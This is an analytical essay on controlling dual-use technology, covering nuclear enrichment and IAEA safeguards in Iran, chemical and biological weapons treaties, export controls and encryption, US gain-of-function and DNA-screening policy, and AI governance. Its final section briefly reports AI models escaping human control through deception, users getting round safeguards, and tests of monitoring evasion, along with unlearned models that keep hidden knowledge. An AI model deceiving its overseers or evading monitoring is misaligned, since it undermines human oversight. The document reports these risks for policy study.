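A country can therefore do most of the work openly, under inspection and for a good reason. A plant that would need a year to make a certain amount of bomb-grade uranium from natural uranium would need about three and a half months if it started with enough uranium enriched to 5%, and about 11 days if it started with enough enriched to 60%. Building the weapon would take longer, and Holdren reports estimates from a month to a year for Iran. But that work can happen in a small secret workshop, so governments have to rely mostly on the enrichment stage for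 a clear warning.

Centrifuges shorten the warning time further. The 1946 advisers thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use a great deal of power, as they did then, but cautioned that this was "not a law of nature". A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than those plants did. Wood and colleagues conclude that it can start turning reactor fuel into bomb material within days, and that inspectors are unlikely to find a secret one unless they already know where to look.

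Forbidding most countries to own centrifuges would restore some of the warning time, but a country with reactors can say that it doesn't want to depend on foreign fuel. Wood and colleagues found this argument hard to dismiss because even if enriching uranium at home cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. Yet a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make material for dozens of bombs a year.

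### Iran: detection without a lasting response

Iran kept its enrichment programme secret for more than 15 years, until outsiders revealed it in 2002. Inspectors then learned a great deal about it. In 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that capped its enrichment and its uranium stockpile and provided for intensive inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By early 2025 inspectors were still visiting Iranian sites almost daily and could report how much uranium the country had enriched to 60%.

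In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The board's rules require it to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, but it put this off in June and again in September to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government (2026). Israel attacked Iran the day after the June finding, and the United States soon joined the attack. A second war began in February 2026. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council, with 23 of its 35 members in favour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged penalties unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

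Iran has shut inspectors out of the bombed sites since the 2025 strikes. In November 2026 the IAEA still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring as long as the United States threatens to attack it.

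The strikes probably destroyed a lot of equipment, but they also deprived the world of its best source of information about the uranium. Safeguards had provided years of warning, which governments used to agree in 2015 on a deal that combined limits with inspections. They never replaced that deal after the United States left it.

The wider treaty is in political trouble too. Its 191 parties review it every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran over how the text should describe Iran's conduct and the attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia blocked agreement in 2022, and the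 United States did so in 2015. The treaty is still legally binding, but these failures leave its parties unable to update terms written before centrifuges spread.

### Chemical weapons: a ban on a purpose, with lists to help inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Water companies lawfully use huge amounts of chlorine, but a soldier who drops a cylinder of it on a village is using a chemical weapon.

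Inspectors can't visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that now goes into plastics.

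The schedules determine what countries must declare and which plants inspectors visit, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichoks weren't on any schedule, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not have covered the attack. Governments added these agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

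The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved more disarmament than the other treaties discussed here. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. But armies gave up less military capability than the tonnage suggests, because gas is awkward to use and masks protect soldiers from much of it.

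The worst failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction but kept some capability, and investigators concluded that its forces used sarin and chlorine again in later years. Inspectors could search more freely for the rest only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none did in its first 25 years.

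Permitted purposes can also become loopholes. The treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which most people take to mean tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling the building with a powerful sedative, and more than 120 hostages died. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* notes that the treaty's scientific advisers consider "non-lethal" an inappropriate term for such chemicals.

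### Biological weapons: a similar ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Much like the chemical weapons rule, this one is based on purpose, so it covers even germs that nobody had imagined in 1975. But the treaty has no inspectors, and its support office has only a handful of staff.

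The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme. When anthrax leaked from the plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the plant. They could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Other countries learned how big the programme was mainly from scientists who defected, starting in 1989.

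From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits from inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. They had a point about missed violations, because a violator can grow a large batch from a few cells instead of keeping a stockpile, and a vaccine factory has much of the same equipment as a weapons factory.

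Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder and riskier. This is convincing for a government programme like the Soviet one, which employed thousands of people at many sites, but much less so for the small groups that worried Joy and Rees, such as five people in a rented laboratory.

Governments set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification again, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. That year Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the treaty, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Without an inspectorate that both sides trust, it is hard to expose a real breach or refute a false accusation.

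### Export controls, from CoCom to Wassenaar

Treaties bind the countries that might build a weapon, and export controls bind their potential suppliers. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom kept lists of nuclear, military and industrial goods, and any member could block another's sale of a listed item.

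CoCom failed to keep some restricted goods from reaching the Soviet Union. It had only 14 staff in the 1980s and no power to punish anyone. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers, which American officials said made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Soviet agents bought other goods through front companies. But stolen machines often came without reliable manuals or any help from the manufacturer, so the controls probably slowed the Soviet Union even when they didn't stop a purchase.

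CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia, and isn't legally binding. The members agree on common lists, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. When they consider adding a dual-use item, they ask whether:

- countries outside the group also supply it
- they can control its export effectively
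- they can describe it clearly and objectively.

Export control lists work badly for published knowledge, which anybody can supply and customs officers can't stop at a border, and for software, which is hard to describe precisely. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list to keep spyware away from repressive governments, but security researchers feared that they would need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The members narrowed the rule in 2017.

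Changing the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists requires every member to agree, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked most significant additions. Other members have worked around this by passing matching rules of their own. Spain, for instance, controlled quantum computers above 34 qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits), and in 2024 Britain, Canada and others introduced similar controls. In 2025 the EU added items to its own list that Wassenaar members hadn't agreed on. The arrangement still exists in 2026, but a smaller group of like-minded countries now creates many of the new controls.

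Countries that could never persuade Russia to accept an export control can quickly agree on one among themselves, but a buyer may then find a supplier outside the group. Such controls work best when the group includes nearly every maker of the item, as it does for the most advanced chipmaking machines.

### The attempt to control encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Banks, spies and criminals all need it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting a missile part.

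American companies mostly responded by selling weaker versions abroad, often with keys only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French student cracked one in about eight days by trying values on computers at universities and research institutes. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many.

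US export controls did not stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. The government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters also printed the source code as a book, because the rules allowed people to export books. People in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 2000 the United States dropped most of the restrictions.

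The controls kept weak encryption in ordinary products for several years, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages. But the people with the most to hide could easily download something better, so the burden fell mainly on ordinary users. Many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick these sites into using it and then break it.

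### What made control work

These results differ in large part because control is easier when a weapon requires scarce materials, the work takes place in visible facilities, there are few suppliers, and the likely users are states that others can deter.

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biology | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Yes, uranium or plutonium fit for a bomb | Partly; chlorine is everywhere | **Mostly lacking**: germs multiply, and many occur in nature | **Lacking**: copies cost almost nothing |
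| Visible facilities | Yes for reactors, less so for centrifuges | Partly, for large-scale production | **Mostly lacking**: ordinary laboratories have similar equipment | **Lacking** for anyone who only runs a program |
| Few suppliers | Yes, despite Khan | Partly, for some ingredients | **Lacking** for most equipment | **Lacking** once anyone publishes the program |
| States that others can deter | Yes, so far | Mostly, but not Aum Shinrikyo | **Lacking** for small groups | **Lacking** for small groups and anonymous attackers |

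Scarce material is probably the most important of the four. Inspectors can count uranium, and a country that loses some can't replace it by copying what is left. The centrifuge weakened the second feature but didn't remove the first. Deterrence matters too, but it works only on people who have something to lose and expect to be identified. Both were true of the Soviet government, but deterrence still wasn't strong enough to make it obey the biological treaty.

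Biology lacks most of these features, which helps explain why American scientific advisers rejected export controls on risky life-science research. Reports from the US National Academies did so in 2004 and again in 2017, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Governments have relied more on rules for laboratories and research funding.

The table covers germs and programs that already exist, but the steps needed to make them can be easier to control. Relatively few companies make long pieces of DNA to order, and training the largest AI models takes scarce chips in data centres that are hard to hide. These are the closest things that biology and software have to a uranium mine. However, machines that make DNA are getting better and cheaper, and once somebody publishes a trained model, others can copy it without the data centre that trained it.

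## Who should decide whether dangerous biology research is done and published?

The scientist, the university, the funder, the journal or the government could decide whether a risky experiment is done or published. Over the past 25 years, American policy has moved this decision from scientists towards the government, and in July 2026 the federal government adopted a ban on funding some experiments.

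### From mousepox to bird flu

In 2001 an Australian team led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported that it had accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed mice, including many vaccinated ones. The team had been trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice, a serious farm pest in Australia. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but smallpox is a close relative, so the paper might have interested somebody who wanted to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The team consulted colleagues and defence officials and decided to publish, partly as a warning. No rule required anyone else's approval. Because nobody had expected the result, a committee reviewing the plans beforehand might well have approved them.

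In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven classes of experiment that deserve review before anyone does them or publishes them. These are experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs
- make a germ more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- make a germ spread more easily
- change which species it infects
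- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

Fink's committee wanted dangerous research to be reviewed rather than banned, and it trusted scientists and their universities to do most of the reviewing. The government set up a national board to advise them.

The board's hardest case was bird flu. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The board saw the papers only after the teams had finished the experiments and sent the results to journals.

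In December 2011 the board advised publishing the conclusions without the details. The next month flu researchers announced a pause in such work, which lasted about a year. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One reason was that nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one, and both papers were out by the end of June. All of these decisions were made after the viruses had been created.

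American policy then moved towards deciding before the work starts.

| Year | What the policy covered | What happened to covered projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven harmful effects, but only in 15 listed germs and toxins | The funding agency reviewed them and asked for a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2014–2017 | Work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread | The government paused funding |
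| 2017 | Enhanced germs likely to spread widely and cause severe disease; no list | A federal committee reviewed them before funding |
| 2024 | A longer list of germs, plus any germ given the potential to cause a pandemic | Institutions and agencies were to review them |
| 2026 | Seven harmful effects in any germ or toxin | No federal funding |

The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The committee that took over in 2017 reviewed only a handful of projects, because the agencies that funded the research also chose which proposals to send it.

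The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it. According to the University of Maine, NIH then ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with weak oversight, and suspended support for it everywhere else.

### The July 2026 ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya calls this the first explicit prohibition.

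The ban covers projects that meet two conditions. The project must aim for, produce or carry a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ easier to spread or recreating an extinct one. It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

The new policy's seven outcomes match those in the 2012 policy almost word for word, but it drops the list of 15 germs. Mousepox was never on that list, so the 2012 policy would not have covered the Australian experiment even if it had received American funding. The new policy probably would, because it applies regardless of intent, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans work based on its purpose.

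Research that only *might* produce one of the outcomes can still get money, after four steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it could, a group of at least five experts at the institution works with the researcher to weigh the risks and benefits, and to change the experiments so that they avoid the banned outcomes.
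3. A single national review body checks the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days and within 30 in urgent cases.
4. The funding agency decides.

The policy calls the national body the "independent third-party review body". This overstates its independence, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say that the rules don't apply to them.

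If an ongoing experiment may meet the definition, the researcher must stop it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Even failing to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous can bring these penalties. According to Mondaq, an institution that makes false certifications may also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

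Computer-only work, including the design of new germs, remains eligible for funding unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make the germ. This limit is easy to enforce, because a laboratory needs money and space, and it doesn't restrict harmless modelling. But a computer design is much easier to copy than a stored germ. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor research that combines AI and biology.

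A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms, which no one has made yet. Some of the scientists who called for a halt in 2024 had been working towards mirror cells, and the group thought success was at least a decade away. Such research is probably easiest to stop now, because few laboratories or companies depend on it yet. The footnote covers whole organisms, not mirror-image molecules, which have possible uses in medicine and can't reproduce by themselves.

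### Too permissive or too restrictive?

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the ways agencies might apply the new U.S. policy on such research "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall is harsher in the same article, and thinks the policy aims to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

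Drug resistance shows why the wording worries people. Companies developing an antiviral drug routinely study how a virus might become resistant to it, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products but doesn't define "essential". Whether a study is legal to fund could depend on what consequences a reviewer imagines.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson calls ASM's complaint nonsense because most of the categories go back to the Fink report, and he welcomes a system that holds scientists responsible for the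 experiments they know best. He is right that the categories aren't new, but Fink's committee used them to decide which projects to discuss. A vague category does more damage when a laboratory can lose five years of funding for guessing wrong about what it covers.

RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published on 2 September 2026, recommends that agencies adopt an objective and transparent framework with defined criteria that both experts and AI systems could use in reviews. This would help most with the phrase "substantial risk", which the policy does not quantify, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same experiment qualifies.

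The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still told researchers to watch for NIH's version. Projects that NIH had already flagged remained paused.

### How likely is a laboratory to start a pandemic?

Supporters of the bird-flu experiments said the work showed which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses and gave governments a reason to prepare vaccines. Before 2011, some virologists doubted that H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals, and the ferret studies largely resolved that doubt. Critics such as Lipsitch replied that the same change can have different effects in another strain, that too few people were sampling wild viruses for the findings to help much, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

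The benefits have to outweigh the risk of an accident, and estimates of that risk are extraordinarily far apart. In 2014 Lipsitch and the physician Tom Inglesby started from four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work in American high-containment laboratories. That is a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that somebody catches something. They took the chance that one worker infected with an easily spread flu virus would start a pandemic as 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives

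0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01% and 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.1%

so they put the yearly chance of a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each laboratory doing such work. Allowing for how many people a pandemic might kill, they expected between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year on average.

Fouchier objected that these figures ignored the precautions in his own laboratory, including special equipment, vaccinated staff and quarantine after any exposure. With those precautions, he estimated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure amounts to one pandemic every 10,000 years, about three million times as often.

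Fouchier's objection to the data was fair, since four infections is a small sample and none of them involved flu. But his own estimate multiplies the chances that several safeguards fail as if the failures were independent. In the CDC anthrax accident, staff wrongly believed that they had killed the bacteria and moved them to laboratories with weaker protection, so one mistake defeated several safeguards at once. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation is badly wrong and that the right figure is 0.01%, the yearly risk is at least 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his estimate. His estimate is therefore too low to be credible, though this doesn't make the other estimate right.

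Unaltered germs can escape too. The flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, which suggests that it came from a freezer, and Wain-Hobson mentions an inadequately weakened vaccine as a possible source. A ban on enhancing germs would not prevent such accidents. NIH's current biosafety rules apply to genetic engineering. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend them to natural germs that cause human disease and require laboratories in the two highest safety classes to report every incident. These reports could eventually provide the accident data that Lipsitch and Fouchier lacked.

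### Information hazards

In 2011, Bostrom defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. He distinguished several kinds. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a genetic sequence. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details, and an *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many known ideas is the dangerous one. The warnings that got al-Qaeda interested in biological weapons were an attention hazard.

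The advisory board's first proposal for the bird-flu papers would have reduced only the data hazard. By then, newspapers around the world had reported that altered H5N1 could spread between mammals, and the argument about censorship had brought the papers far more attention.

Secrecy also prevents other scientists from checking a result and vaccine developers from using it. But publishing by mistake is harder to correct than delaying by mistake, because a journal can't take a paper back from everyone who has read it. This favours delay when a result is hard to judge, especially if defenders can use the time. In 2025 researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. The suppliers of that software wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep.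 India can make it affordable*. A few months' notice works well for software, but it would have helped much less with the mousepox result, because a new smallpox vaccine would take years.

American officials can't easily order a journal to hold back a paper. Since 1985, federal policy has been to leave basic research open unless the government classifies it, so the board could only advise. The 2026 policy requires researchers to consider information hazards among other harms, but it leaves publication decisions to the journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review of risky papers.

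### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories could all do the same dangerous project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. With fifty laboratories it is over 99%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise even if no laboratory is reckless, because the project happens if only the most optimistic one judges it safe. The same problem affects publication, since an author rejected by one journal can try another.

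The 65% figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers and think in similar ways. If all ten relied on the same study of how a virus spreads, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would be 10%. The real chance is probably between 10% and 65%. Shared errors make it less likely that at least one laboratory goes wrong, but they also mean that no laboratory will object when all of them are wrong.

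The calculation also assumes that the laboratories don't learn from one another. A scientist who knew that nine other teams had considered and rejected the project would have a strong reason to reconsider. But scientists often can't know this, because researchers don't publish papers about experiments they decided against.

A collective decision largely removes the curse. If the project needed a majority vote of the ten laboratories, the chance of wrongly approving it would fall to about 1 in 7,000, again assuming independent errors. This is the best argument for taking the decision away from individual laboratories, and it applies even if the scientists are careful and well-intentioned.

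Too many vetoes can block safe and useful research. Under the 2026 policy, the researcher, the institution, the national body and the funding agency can each stop a proposal. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting such a project, together they would block 34% of them. ASM's fears are reasonable if reviewers are nervous, which is likely when they face penalties for approving too much but none for approving too little.

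No American body can make these decisions for the whole world. Fouchier works in the Netherlands, and the ban doesn't cover privately funded research, although institutions with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind. The policy calls on other countries to stop such research but can't force them to.

### Review, insurance and DNA screening

Institutional review gives the decision to people who understand the experiment, but they are also the applicant's colleagues, and their university earns money from the grant. The 2026 policy forbids conflicts of interest among reviewers, but everyone on a campus has some interest in its income. Review also relies heavily on the researcher to notice the danger and describe the project honestly. It can stop a careless experiment but not a planned attack, because the attacker wouldn't submit a proposal.

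Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues at Oxford suggested requiring laboratories to insure against the harm they might cause. Safer designs would cost less to insure, and insurers, unlike committees, would have their own money at stake. But the premium would be hard to set because estimates of the risk differ so widely. If each death counted as $100,000, far less than governments normally use, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies a fair premium of $200 million a year per laboratory. Fouchier's figure implies about $3,000, even if the pandemic killed a billion people. No insurer could pay for a billion deaths, so the state would have to cover the worst cases, as it does for nuclear power stations. And if a terrorist used a published result ten years later, it would be very hard to trace the harm back to the laboratory and hold it liable.

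DNA screening can cover people who never deal with a committee or insurer. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the industry executive Jason Gammack explains that a supplier compares each order with the sequences of known germs and toxins. If something matches, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that American companies began screening orders voluntarily after scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. But a supplier that skips the checks has lower costs and may win the order.

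On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more bases, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. Government testers will try to fool the screening systems. Machines that make DNA in a laboratory must not run any job that a verified system hasn't authorised. Under NIH's guidance, the rule for DNA orders applies from July 2027 and the one for machines from October.

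The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover private laboratories, individuals, or machines that laboratories already own. In the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but thinks a determined person could get round the length threshold, and Gronvall points out that people can alter a germ without ordering its DNA. Screening would also do little about accidents, since a well-known laboratory with an approved project would normally pass the customer check.

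Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to orders that don't involve federal money. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Customers could still order from abroad, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. That is plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier with no American customers wouldn't have this reason to screen.

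## How can AI models be governed when the same skill helps and harms?

A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, but no such list exists for hacking. Suppose a programmer at a bank asks an AI model to look for flaws in the bank's payment software. The model has to read the code, find the mistake and work out how an outsider could use it. A thief needs the same help, and the two differ only at the last step, when the programmer repairs the flaw and the thief exploits it. Even a request for a working attack is weak evidence of bad intent, because defenders often write one to show that a flaw is real.

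An AI company therefore can't simply build a model that is good at repairing software and bad at breaking into it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds that a second model trained on the first model's harmless answers may pick up skills that also work for attacks. This leaves companies and governments to control what goes into a model, who can build one, and who can use it.

### The "dual-use foundation model"

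An executive order signed by US President Biden on 30 October 2023 defined a *dual-use foundation model* as an AI model that was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and could be used in many settings. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

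The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because users sometimes get round them.

Companies had to report to the government their plans to train such models, how they protected the parameters from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. Because nobody can test a model for dangerous skills before it exists, the rule applied, until officials wrote better criteria, to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

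President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the federal definition lapsed with it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, while the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25.

### Why training compute is a poor sign of danger

Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text (a token is a word or part of one). A model with a trillion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need

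6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the company's electricity use and chips. But compute measures only what goes into training, and the same amount produces a more capable model every year.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. Anthropic would not have had to report most of them if the 2023 order had still been in force.

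Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he says that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has proposed since June lowering it to 10^25. This would help for a while, but if better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of skill to a third each year, the lower threshold would also be out of date in about two years.

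OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed instead measuring how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. A lower "loss" means better predictions. Kaplan replied that developers can add a great deal of skill afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

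| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan prefers combining several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the company.

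Governments can still use compute to decide whom to inspect, much as a tax office might look first at large companies. But a compute threshold fails when a government treats every model below it as safe.

### Can a developer leave out the dangerous part?

The earliest place to control a model's skills is its training data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The company said it would publish the model's trained parameters, or "weights", by 4 November.

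*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the material. Each model had up to three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

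| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points. Removing the material most obviously connected with hacking reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement presumably came from getting better at programming in general, which is what Moonshot's customers want.

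The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can keep trying. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, five attempts with the released model would be more likely to produce a success than three with the uncut version. This somewhat understates the benefit of the cuts, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the released model may never succeed at a few of them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further on the missing material.

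Deleting knowledge after training seems to work worse. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined 23 public models that developers had put through "unlearning", techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous material. The models' scores on a standard multiple-choice test about cyberattacks had dropped towards the level of guessing. But Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of them still gave the highest probability to the text of the right answer on most of the questions the original model had got right. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back. The researchers didn't test whether the models could help with a real attack, but a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. They suggest keeping dangerous material separate from the start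 of training.

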